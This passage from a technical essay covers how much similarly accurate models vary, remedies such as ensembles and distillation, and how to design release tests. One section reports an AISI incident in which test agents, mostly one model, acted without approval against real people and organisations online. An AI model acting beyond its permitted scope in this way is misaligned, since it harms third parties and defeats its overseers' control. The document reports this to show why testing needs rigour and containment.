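Similarly accurate models do not always disagree this much. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether an inmate will return to prison after release. They used records of past releases to build 78 alternative models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups, then tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. The models gave quite different weights to the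 same facts about a person, but two models picked at random gave the same prediction for about 91% of people.

The agreement could have been far lower. If each of many models is wrong about a share e of people, and the errors fall as evenly as possible, then about eK of the K models are wrong about any given person and the rest are right. Two randomly chosen models then agree with a probability of only about

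1 − 2e(1 − e).

Models of this kind were wrong about roughly 35% of the people tested, so the formula gives an expected agreement of 54%. The actual agreement was much higher because the models mostly made the same mistakes. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements, such as a rule that progress in rehabilitation must never raise a person's risk score, may have increased agreement. Earlier studies of COMPAS, an American tool, imposed no such requirements and often reported more disagreement.

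Singh and Castillo describe the arbitrariness as limited, but about 30% of the people in their test, or some 560, received conflicting predictions from the 78 models. Both descriptions are accurate. Ambiguity includes everyone for whom even one model's prediction differs from the rest, so it is an upper limit on how many people are exposed among the models examined. Average disagreement is the estimated number of results that would change if the prison service replaced one of these models with another, about 170 of the 1,881. That is still a lot for decisions about people's liberty. Most of these people had scores close to the threshold, so an institution can at least identify many of them in advance.

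### When only the arithmetic changes

An unchanged model can give some people different results on different computers. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) asked whether numerical settings alone could alter a fairness audit, which compares a system's selection and error rates across groups. They kept the model, records, threshold and audit program fixed. The tasks used public data on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission, and the decisions were hypothetical.

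A decision can flip only if

|s − t| ≤ |δ|,

where s is the person's score, t is the threshold and δ is the error that the arithmetic adds. Very few people are that close. With a small language model making 204,204 decisions, a common setting that keeps about three decimal digits in part of the calculation flipped 41 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another. The two sets had only about 22 decisions in common, so the choice of processor partly determined who was affected. No audit verdict changed under the tests that the researchers had planned in advance. Some of the small model's thresholds were unrealistic, which makes the number of flips a rough guide at best.

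Compressing a model for faster use had a much larger effect. A larger language model selected 45% of people in the employment task at full precision, but 54% in an 8-bit format. The gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points. The audit's limit was 5 points, so the compressed model passed and the original failed. But the compressed model was not necessarily fairer, because the gap exceeded the limit again when the researchers made it select as many people as the original had. The 8-bit format also rounds the model's weights and comes with different software, so the effect can't be attributed to arithmetic alone. A team can probably treat a change of processor as a minor hazard for most people, but it should treat a compressed model as a new one and repeat its tests.

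### Whether the variation reaches human decisions

In many high-stakes uses, a person makes the final decision. That person's judgment might keep differences between models from affecting the outcome, or it might not. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this during a real admissions cycle at a selective American university.

Researchers used the same method to train two models to predict an applicant's chance of admission, one on a single year of applications and the other on two. Each model scored every applicant from 1 to 10. The models were similarly accurate, but their scores differed for 73.2% of the 19,545 applications. When the scores differed, the average gap was about two points. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the admissions officers, who did not know which model it came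 from.

If the officers had followed the scores closely, applicants would have been admitted more often when officers saw the higher of their two scores. Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, the admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher when officers saw the higher score (standard error 0.33, p = 0.21), which is not a clear effect. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 points. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so an increase of 1.1 points, which the experiment can't rule out, would improve an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter.

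The result also depends on how the university used the scores. Officers read essays, recommendations and school records, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. A nurse with 30 seconds for each alarm has far less information to check a model's output against. Other field research that Lee and colleagues review has mixed results. Staff on a child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Kentucky judges, who could override recommendations based on a risk score, more often did so to set harsher bail terms for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. In another experiment, people monitoring a system were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

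Having a person involved is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe. The hospital group could test its doctors as the university tested its officers, by showing them outputs chosen at random from two acceptable models. Testing on current cases could endanger patients, so it would be better to start with past ones.

### The reply that people are inconsistent too

Defenders of automated decisions often answer that people's decisions vary too. Two doctors can disagree about the same patient, and one doctor can judge the same case differently on different days. Lee and colleagues list consistency among the usual arguments for models, since people work under time pressure and their judgement is noisy. If the people who would otherwise decide are even less consistent than an unstable model, rejecting the model could do more harm than using it.

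The reply is reasonable, but it needs evidence from the same cases. Several doctors would have to judge the same 1,000 patients independently, using the same information as the model. Disagreement between doctors corresponds to training variation. Each doctor would also have to judge some cases again weeks later without recognising them, and changes in a doctor's judgments correspond to execution variation. The hospital should then compare the doctors alone with the doctors using the model, because that is the choice it faces.

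That comparison should cover the kinds of mistakes made as well as consistency. Suppose two doctors disagree about 150 of the 1,000 patients and two versions of the model disagree about 80. The model is more consistent, but it is more dangerous if its mistakes are mostly missed bleeds and the doctors' are mostly needless scans.

One model used everywhere differs from many inconsistent people with the same error rate, because its mistakes fall on the same people every time. Suppose five banks each have a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a sound borrower. The average number of wrong refusals is the same whether the banks use separate loan officers or a shared model. If the loan officers err independently, the chance that all five banks refuse her, leaving her unable to borrow, is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same model, it is 1 in 10.

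Lockfisch and colleagues cite the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong unless the person has a separate right to a non-arbitrary one. Lockfisch and colleagues argue that patients have such a right because they are owed consistent, evidence-based care. Variation between models can benefit borrowers, since a person rejected by one lender may be accepted by another, but it does little for a patient who has time to reach only one hospital.

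A shared model also makes a second opinion less useful, since another copy will usually repeat the answer. Singh and Castillo add that prisoners rarely know how a score works, so they can't show that an equally good model would have rated them a lower risk.

People's errors are not fully independent either. Doctors learn from the same textbooks, and judges can share prejudices. One model is also easier to test than 100 doctors, and a single repair fixes it in every hospital. These are good reasons to use a shared model, provided someone does the testing and makes the repair.

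The remaining difference is how much the total harm can vary. If 100 doctors miss 5% of urgent cases on average, with some missing 2% and others 14%, their differences largely average out, and the eight hospitals miss about 50 of their 1,000 urgent patients every year. With one shared model, they might miss 50 or 140, depending on which version they installed. A fair comparison with the doctors therefore includes both a typical version of the model and the worst plausible one.

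## Reducing the variation before release

The hospital group should not release its scan model until training is steadier or the tests are better. Engineers can change the training, combine several models, train for the worst cases, pick the best of many runs, or keep each new model's behavior close to that of the one it replaces. These remedies reduce different kinds of variation, so a team has to choose remedies for the kind it has measured.

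### Making the training steadier

Repairing the training method is usually the best place to start because it adds little or no overhead once the system is in use. Normalisation almost eliminated the failures of Bjorck and colleagues' simulated walker. In Tanaka and Mahmood's tests, it generally helped PPO but not SAC.

They tried two forms, separately and together. Layer normalisation takes the numbers inside a layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Penultimate-layer normalisation divides the list of numbers x that enters the network's last layer by its length:

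x / ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + …).

The lists (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8), so a network can't make its output extreme just by scaling up these numbers.

To tell a real improvement from runs that now all fail alike, Tanaka and Mahmood calculate two ratios for each task:

ρ = IPR-90 with the change / IPR-90 without it,

κ = median without the change / median with it.

The IPR-90 is the range that covers the central 90% of runs. If both ratios are below 1, the runs have become more alike and the typical run has improved. Two hypothetical changes to an agent show why both are necessary:

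| | IPR-90 | Median score | ρ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 40% | 500 | | |
| Change 1 | 10% | 600 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Change 2 | 4% | 20 | 0.10 | 25 |

Judged by ρ alone, change 2 is the better one, although it ruins the typical run.

PPO benefited most clearly from combining both forms of normalisation. The researchers kept each algorithm's default settings, so SAC might respond better to normalisation after retuning. SAC may also not have the problem that normalisation fixes, because it rewards an agent for varying its actions, which could already discourage extreme outputs.

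The two ratios can still fail to show that the lower tail has got worse. Suppose the 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile are 50, 51 and 90 before a change and 20, 52 and 53 after it. The range has narrowed from 40 to 33 and the median has risen, but the bad runs are much worse, so engineers should compare the 5th percentiles too.

Changes to supervised training can also reduce variation. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* cites earlier work on BERT-Large, the language model whose fine-tuning varied so much. That work recommends warming up the learning rate, training longer with smaller steps, and including a correction that some versions of the Adam method omit. In the study's own image experiments, augmentation reduced the variation, for reasons that remain unclear. Real differences in quality between runs appeared at about the learning rate where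 average accuracy began to fall, so a team that stays below that rate may avoid much of the variation without losing accuracy.

A larger model can reduce variation between training runs if it is also more accurate. Lockfisch and colleagues compared networks with 5.3 million and 19.5 million weights, training 50 copies of each. On breast ultrasounds, the larger network raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% and reduced the standard deviation between copies from 3.7 to 1.4 percentage points. The share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, accuracy and overall agreement hardly changed, but about 5% of the images moved into or out of the group on which all copies agreed. A larger model can therefore change which patients get an arbitrary result even when average accuracy and overall agreement stay about the same.

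### Voting and averaging

An ensemble reduces the influence of any one training run. Suppose that, for a particular patient, a training method usually produces models that recommend a scan, but 20% of its models do not. If a hospital trains five models independently and follows the majority, the vote departs from the usual answer only when at least three of them do:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058, or about 6%.

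For a patient on whom 45% of models depart, the same calculation gives a 41% chance that the vote departs, so voting hardly helps. Reducing that chance to 6% would take roughly 240 models. A small ensemble therefore helps least for the patients whose results depend most on luck.

Correlation weakens the vote further. Suppose each model still departs 20% of the time, but half of those departures come from something all five models share, such as an unusual set of patient records in this year's training data. In 10% of years, all five depart together. In the other years, each departs independently with a probability of about 11%, and the majority departs about 1.2% of the time. Overall, the majority departs in about 11% of years (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.012), and adding more models cannot bring that below 10%.

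Averaging numerical scores has a similar limit. If n models have a standard deviation σ and a correlation r between each pair, their average has a standard deviation of

σ √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n).

With σ = 5 and five models, the standard deviation of the averaged prediction is 2.2 if r is 0 and 3.9 if r is 0.5. If r is 0.5, averaging more models cannot reduce it below 3.5.

An ensemble that varies only the seed therefore cannot average out the variation that comes from which records happen to be in the training data. The bootstrap is an alternative that trains each member on a different random resample of the records. Lockfisch and colleagues object that it takes a lot of computation, since some statisticians recommend at least 200 models, and that resampling can lose scarce examples of rare diseases. They prefer to train every member on all the data. This is reasonable for reducing variation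 between seeds, but a hospital that retrains each year on new patients still has to measure how much the whole ensemble changes.

Voting also brings a system closer to the method's usual answer, which may be wrong. In the earlier example of three scan models tested on 1,000 patients, each model made 100 mistakes. A majority vote makes 80. It is right in the 90 cases where only one model errs, but wrong in the 30 where two err and the 50 where all three do.

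Averaging the outputs of several models needs extra care in controllers because the average of two good actions can be a bad one. If one model steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight into it.

### Abstaining when the models disagree

An ensemble can also decline to answer when its members disagree and pass the case to a person. With the strictest rule, it answers only if all five models agree:

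| Each model departs from the usual answer | Majority vote departs | Unanimous vote departs | Ensemble abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 6% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 45% of the time | 41% | 2% | 93% |

Of the 1,000 scan patients, the three-model version would answer 880 cases and get 50 of them wrong, an error rate of 5.7% instead of 10%. Doctors would decide the other 120 cases, but they would get no warning about the 50 errors.

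Lockfisch and colleagues tested this rule with ensembles of two, five and ten medical-image models. It generally improved accuracy on the cases the ensembles answered, at the cost of answering fewer. On the chest X-rays, some images remained consistently wrong. For one type of network, the table shows how often a second predictor confirmed the first one's answer:

| Images | Two single models | Two ensembles of ten |
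|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Abdominal scans | 95.9% | 97.5% |
| Retinal scans | 94.6% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-rays | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| Breast ultrasounds | 90.0% | 87.9% |

The fall on breast ultrasounds probably comes from the measure rather than a failure of the method. Two ensembles of ten models will almost never unanimously give opposite answers. Even if the method's models are evenly split over an image, the chance is about two in a million. The unconfirmed 12% must therefore be almost entirely images on which the second ensemble abstained. Lockfisch and colleagues call the ensemble figures conservative for this reason. The practical drawback is that replacing the ensemble would change which patients are sent to a doctor.

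Unanimity becomes harder to reach as an ensemble grows. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest that the statistical rule in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2022), by Black, Leino and Fredrikson, may suit deployment better. A selective ensemble answers only if its vote would be unlikely when the two leading answers were equally common among all the models the method could produce. At the 5% level, ten models must favor one answer by at least nine to one, and twenty models by at least fifteen to five. Five models are too few, because even a unanimous vote would occur by chance 6.25% of the time. The rule limits the chance of giving an answer other than the method's usual one to 5%, but it does not limit how often that usual answer is wrong.

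When nobody is available to decide the contested cases, an institution can resolve them in favour of the person whom a mistake would harm. Singh and Castillo propose this for their prison risk scores, giving each inmate the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces. They object to ensembles because they are harder to interpret, and to random choice because the people affected tend to dislike it.

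| On 1,881 people released in 2019 | Single models, on average | Lowest-risk rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rated likely to return to prison | 43.0% of those who did not return | 27.8% |
| Wrongly rated unlikely to return | 17.0% of those who returned | 31.1% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the two groups' accuracies) | 70.0% | 70.6% |

The lowest-risk rule spared about 200 people a wrong high-risk rating but missed nearly 80 more who did return. Balanced accuracy barely changed, so the rule mainly exchanged one kind of error for the other. Whether that is an improvement depends on the harm each error causes. The equivalent rule for urgent brain scans would do the reverse and order a scan if any model recommends one. Both rules become more extreme as models are added, so an institution should decide which models to include before using either rule.

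### Training for the worst cases

Instead of an agent's average reward, reinforcement learning can maximise its CVaR, the average over the worst share α of its attempts. If R is the total reward of one attempt, or episode, the objective is

maximise CVaR_α(R) = max over c of { c − E[max(c − R, 0)] / α }.

The best value of c is the α-quantile, the reward that separates the worst attempts from the rest. A simple training procedure repeats three steps:

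1. Let the agent make N attempts and sort them by reward.
2. Find the threshold q that separates the worst αN attempts from the others.
3. Change the agent's weights in the direction

(1 / αN) Σ (R_i − q) ∇ log P(i),

where the sum covers only the worst attempts, and ∇ log P(i) is the direction that makes the agent's actions in attempt i more likely. Because R_i − q is never positive, the update makes those actions less likely, and it does so most strongly for the worst attempts.

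This procedure wastes data because, with α at 5%, only five of every 100 attempts affect the weights. The agent also learns nothing directly from its successes. Learning can stop altogether if many attempts tie for the lowest score. For example, if α is 10% and 20% of attempts score zero, the lowest possible reward, all the worst attempts score exactly q and every term in the sum is zero. Engineers can reduce these problems by starting with the ordinary average and lowering α gradually. In a simulator, they can also generate difficult conditions more often than they occur in reality, then correct for this by reweighting the attempts in the calculation.

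Reducing variation usually lowers average performance. The delivery robot earns 90 points by the direct route, except on the 1% of trips that destroy it, when it earns nothing, so it averages 89.1. It earns 80 by the safe route.

| Share of worst trips counted (α) | Direct route | Safe route | Route the objective favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | 89.1 | 80 | Direct |
| 10% | 81 | 80 | Direct |
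| 5% | 72 | 80 | Safe |

The objective favours the safe route only when α is below 9%, and switching to that route lowers the reward by about nine points a trip. A team that chose 10% because it is a common figure would still send the robot through the crowd. The right α depends on how often the disaster happens and how bad it is, and the reward has to reflect the harm.

CVaR training makes one agent's bad attempts less severe, but it does not directly make separately trained agents more alike. It may make them differ more, since updates based on fewer attempts are noisier. Engineers can use CVaR across training runs to choose between methods, but training on it directly would take a great deal of computation because each data point would be a complete run.

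### Choosing the best of several runs

Many teams train several models and release the one that scores best on validation data, which is held out for choosing between models. If ten equally good models have scores that vary by chance along a bell curve, the highest score is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. That advantage is selection bias and disappears on new data.

When the models do differ in quality, part of the advantage is real. If σ_q is the standard deviation of true quality and σ_s that of the scores, and both follow bell curves, the real share is

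σ_q² / σ_s².

The spreads that *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* measured give very different results for the best of ten:

| Training | Apparent advantage (points) | Expected real advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Image network, 64 passes | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| BERT-Base, fine-tuned | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned | 3.4 | 3.0 |

These estimates are rough, especially for BERT-Large, whose results may not follow a bell curve. They agree with the study's conclusion that repeated fine-tuning is worthwhile for BERT-Large but only fits the choice of model to the validation data for BERT-Base.

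*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that a much larger search helped only slightly. Probes are small classifiers that read the internal activity of a language model, here Google's Gemini. The researchers trained each design with 100 seeds and chose the one with the lowest validation error. Compared with the middle seed, this reduced test error by 0.008 on average, but the median reduction was only 0.003. They advise teams to prioritize searching for a better design. The seed that performed best on the test data was often much better than the chosen one, but some of that gap is luck, because that seed was picked from 100 after seeing the test results.

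A validation score can also measure a model's performance under the wrong conditions. In *A Discrete Generative Model of Neuronal Spiking Activity on Microelectrode Arrays*, Tanveer, Mostajo-Radji and Wang (2026) trained the last stage of a model of brain-tissue activity four times. Their deployment score measures how well the model ranks the right pattern when it uses its own estimate of where activity occurs.

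| Run | Validation score | Deployment score |
|---|---|---|
| Released version | 0.2136 | 0.2035 |
| Seed 101 | 0.2125 | 0.2058 |
| Seed 202 | 0.2123 | 0.2045 |
| Seed 303 | 0.2138 | 0.2065 |

The released version had the second-best validation score and the worst deployment score. But seed 303 was best on both, and all four deployment scores lie within 1.5% of one another. The correlation between validation and deployment scores is about 0.1, but four runs are too few to estimate it reliably. The choice of seed mattered little here, since the training stage improved the deployment score by about five times the gap between the best and worst runs.

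A team that compares settings using only one seed may reach a conclusion that another seed would reverse. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) compared ordinary validation with rules meant to find settings that work better under new conditions. One such rule chose different settings from ordinary validation in 12 cases. In 10 of them, its settings did better with some of the five seeds and worse with others. The same was true of another rule in 11 of 14 cases.

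After discarding clear failures, a team should test the chosen model on data that was not used to choose it, and report that score instead of the score it was chosen for.

### Keeping predictions stable when a model is replaced

Retraining can change many people's results even when accuracy improves. Suppose a model that reads scans is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, and the retrained version is right for 920. The new version could have fixed 20 mistakes and changed nothing else, so that 2% of predictions changed, or it could have fixed 70 and introduced 50 new ones, so that 12% changed. Engineers call this percentage churn.

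Churn falls if the new model learns partly from the old one's outputs, a technique called distillation. For each training case, the engineer replaces the recorded label with

(1 − λ) × label + λ × old model's probability,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the old model's influence. If a patient needed no scan (a label of 0), the old model gave a probability of 0.3 and λ is 0.5, the new target is 0.15. The old probabilities tell the new model how to treat borderline cases that the labels alone leave open, so its answers on those cases are more likely to match the old ones.

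The new model can also inherit the old one's mistakes. If the hospital has bought a new scanner or its patients have changed, the old outputs may be misleading, and the engineer should reduce λ. Using old outputs only on cases the old model got right limits the damage. If the old model came from an unlucky training run, the new one can preserve the resulting errors. Training the new model to match the average output of an ensemble is safer, and the hospital then has to run only one model in daily use.

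*Phantom Gains* (2026) aimed to improve a language model, not to keep its answers stable, but it shows why a team should count gains and losses separately after training on a model's outputs. It counted how many of the same 175 problems the model learned and lost in each run. Training on the model's own majority answers gained 20 problems and lost 11 with one seed, gained 19 and lost 29 with another, and gained 18 and lost 24 with a third. STaR, a method that trains on reasoning that led to correct answers, gained more than it lost with all three. Three seeds are too few to settle which method is better, but they show that an update that succeeds with one seed can fail with another.

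### Choosing a remedy

Teams can combine these remedies, and they should then measure how much the system they will release varies from run to run. If the hospital group decides on ensembles of five, its 40 trained models make eight separate ensembles, and the differences between those eight are the ones that matter to patients.

| Remedy | What it reduces | Main cost | How it fails | When to choose it |
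|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier training | Differences between training runs | Experiments for each algorithm | A repair for one algorithm does nothing for another, or all runs become equally bad | First, whenever some runs fail |
| Voting or averaging | Effects of independent luck | Training and running several models | Members share errors, or are almost evenly split | Individual predictions vary and computing is affordable |
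| Abstaining on disagreement | Arbitrary automatic answers | People must handle the remaining cases | Unanimous errors pass unnoticed | A competent person has time to decide |
| CVaR training | Severity of one agent's worst attempts | More data and a lower average | α is too large, or learning stalls | Rare bad attempts cause serious harm and a good simulator exists |
| Picking the best run | The chance of releasing a clearly bad model | Several training runs and fresh test data | Luck decides between similar models | Real differences in quality are large |
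| Training on old outputs | Changed predictions after retraining | Keeping and running the old model during training | Old errors survive | The old model is sound and conditions have changed little |

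## Setting and passing a release test

Steadier training improves the whole range of models a team might get, but the team releases only one of them. A release test decides whether that one is good enough. It has five steps:

1. Fix the release thresholds, the limits that the system must meet.
2. Freeze the exact system that will go into use.
3. Run it on many independent cases.
4. Search deliberately for failures that ordinary cases rarely trigger.
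5. Release it in stages, to a few people first.

Setting the limits before testing keeps a team from choosing them to fit the results. If the team changes the system after testing, the results apply only to the earlier version.

### Fixing the limits and freezing the system

Suppose the hospital group has combined five scan models into an ensemble, and its doctors decide that the ensemble may miss at most 7% of the patients who need an urgent scan. The group has set aside the records of 1,000 such patients and wants 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below the limit. It should accept the ensemble only if it misses at most 56 of them, because a system with a true miss rate of 7% would miss that few less than 5% of the time.

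This rule also rejects some good systems. An ensemble with a true miss rate of 5% would fail about 17% of the time, while one with a rate of 14% would almost always fail. To reject good ensembles less often, the group needs to include more patients in the test rather than loosen the limit.

A system can meet an overall limit and still fail a small group of patients. If 60 of the 1,000 take blood thinners, finding no misses among them shows only that their miss rate is below about 5%. The doctors should decide beforehand whether that is enough. Some failures, such as the safety violations that Rabanser and colleagues keep out of their overall score, should also have a separate limit.

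Freezing the system involves more than saving the weights. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) identifies an agent in use by its model version, control software and that software's settings, tools, access rights, hosting environment, responsible owner and the time when all these were in force.

When a supplier replaces the model, the team has to test again, and the average may not show what has changed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* compares two versions task by task with McNemar's test. If b tasks become reliable, meaning that the agent now solves them in every attempt, and c tasks stop being reliable, the test calculates

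(b − c)² / (b + c).

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. If an update to the shop's refund agent makes 9 kinds of refund reliable and 25 unreliable, the value is 16²/34, or about 7.5. The update is then a clear step backwards, even if average success barely changes. In the study, a round of revising the agents' written plans gave the Kimi agent a net gain of 19 reliable tasks and the Claude agent a net loss of 15.

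### How many trials a limit requires

The earlier formula for the number of training runs, n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), also works for independent trials of one finished system, where p is the share of cases in which it fails. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so

n ≈ 3/p.

A team needs 2,995 trials with no failures to say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

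A team can also plan for one failure. The chance of seeing at most one must then be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05.

This takes about 4,740 trials for the same limit. The extra trials make the test fairer to a good system, as the last column shows.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing for a system that fails once in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
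| 1 | about 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 97% |

The team must choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans 2,995 trials, sees one failure and only then extends the test to 4,740, a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. If the team tests 14 such systems in turn, the chance that at least one passes the 2,995-trial test by luck rises to 51%. A team that reports a pass should therefore also report the failed attempts before it.

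The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If the shop runs its agent 60 times on each of 50 past refunds, it has 3,000 attempts but only 50 cases. If none of those refunds involves a foreign currency, no number of repetitions will reveal that the agent mishandles foreign refunds. Repetition measures how much the agent's results vary on the same case, and pass^k is a suitable limit for that variation. Finding problems with other kinds of cases requires testing new ones.

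A pass also provides almost no evidence about the next retrained model. All 2,995 trials used one set of weights, so they count as only one successful trial of the training method. With n = 1, the formula gives 95% confidence only that the method produces bad models less than 95% of the time.

### What a few runs can miss

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered that agents in one of its computer-security exercises had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 such runs among 122. Nobody had asked for or approved these actions, and AISI found no evidence that they caused real-world harm.

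If every run had the same 8.2% chance of showing this behaviour, a tester would miss it 65% of the time with five runs and 8% of the time with thirty. But the runs covered seven models, and nine of the ten cases came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. The other came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Rate assumed | Chance that five runs miss it | Chance that thirty runs miss it |
|---|---|---|
| All models together, 10 in 122 | 65% | 8% |
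| Mythos 5, 9 in 43 | 31% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 1 in 35 | 87% | 42% |

The combined rate would therefore mislead someone who planned to use GPT-5.6 Sol, for which thirty runs may well be too few. The other five models had 44 clean runs between them, or about nine each, and nine clean runs can't rule out a rate as high as 28%.

These figures illustrate the danger of small samples and are not estimates for ordinary use. Later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to treat the exercise as impossible to complete within its scope.

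A completion score would not have exposed the problem, since an agent can reach its goal and do harm on the way. Testers have to define forbidden actions in advance and check the record of every run for them. They also have to contain the test. AISI noticed the incident because its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. AISI is now adding tighter internet controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test.

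### Targets that testing cannot reach

The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure, so testing soon becomes impractical. American aviation regulators, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software against a similar target. Their example program has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, so it fails about once every 10 billion hours on average. With 10,000 copies running day and night, engineers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. By the 3/p rule, they would need about 342 years without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the software meets the target.

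Engineers can't count on reaching the target faster by repairing each fault they find and projecting the improvement forward, because each remaining fault causes failures more rarely than the last and so takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli tried this projection with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

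Those calculations assume a system that receives ten inputs a second. If it received only one a day, and each took a tenth of a second to test, engineers could reach the same target in about 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

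Tests of learned systems are often limited by the number of real cases with known answers rather than by computing time. The scan ensemble might process 3,000 patient records in minutes, but the eight hospitals see only 1,000 urgent patients a year. To show a miss rate below one in 1,000, they would need three years of urgent patients with no misses.

Self-driving cars face both limits. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far test cars would have to drive. The times in brackets are for 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour.

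| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (human rate: 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (human rate: 190 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 1.6 million miles (1 month) |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

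A test can therefore show how a system compares with human drivers on crashes long before it can do so on deaths. The human benchmark also changes over time. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

Fleets are much larger now. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, close to the first figure in the table. But the table's figure assumes an unchanged system and no deaths, and Waymo has revised its software over those miles. The company was also already running driverless cars on public roads, which a release test is supposed to authorise beforehand. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers also need simulations, focused tests and pilot studies, and that some uncertainty will remain even then.

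### Searching for failures on purpose

Random testing is a poor way to find failures that require an unusual combination of circumstances. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) with a simulated humanoid and simulated driving, where random testing could miss failures even when it used as much computing as training had. They instead trained a second program to predict which conditions would make the agent fail. Because the finished agent failed too rarely to provide many examples, the second program learned from weaker versions of the agent. It then found failures in minutes to hours, while random testing took days.

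A search for failures doesn't by itself show how often they will happen in use. Forty crashes found in a search might mean one crash a day in use or one a century. To estimate the rate, testers have to know how much more often the search picks each condition than that condition occurs in reality.

Suppose one trip in 1,000 is icy, and a vehicle crashes on 20% of icy trips but never otherwise. Random testing would produce an average of one crash in 5,000 trips. If the testers put ice on half of the simulated trips, one trip in ten ends in a crash. They weight each crash by 0.001/0.5, the ratio of the real frequency of ice to its frequency in the test. The estimated crash rate is 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0002, which is again one in 5,000, but estimating it this way takes far fewer trips. Uesato and colleagues used this kind of correction to estimate failure rates. It requires an accurate simulator and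 realistic figures for how often each condition occurs, and it can't account for crashes in tunnels if the test never includes tunnels.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast failures too rare to appear in a small test. They estimated the probability that each test request would lead to an unwanted answer, and found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of requests grows. Developers can therefore use a test with thousands of requests to forecast failures that might appear among up to 1,000 times as many. The forecast works only if real users send requests similar to those in the test.

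A team should judge each failure by the harm it could cause and keep the case for later tests. After a repair, the team also needs to test new cases, because the repair may have fixed only the case the team happened to find. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, since a different search might have found one.

### Testing a new policy on past records

A system that chooses treatments is harder to test on old records than one that makes predictions. If a new policy would have given a patient a different dose, the record doesn't show what would have happened. Off-policy evaluation estimates the new policy's results by giving more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what it would have chosen:

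estimate = (1/n) Σ_i R_i × Π_t [ π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t) ].

Here R_i is patient i's outcome, and π(a | s) is the probability that a policy chooses action a in situation s. Π denotes the product of the ratios for all the decisions about that patient, which is called an importance weight.

These weights can make the estimate very unstable. Suppose the old policy chose the higher of two doses 10% of the time, and the new one would choose it 90% of the time. After one decision, a patient who got the higher dose has a weight of 9, and a patient who got the lower dose has a weight of 1/9. Each further decision multiplies the patient's weight by another factor. The table shows roughly how many patients treated under the new policy would give as precise an estimate as 10,000 old records.

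| Decisions per patient | Largest weight | What 10,000 old records are worth |
|---|---|---|
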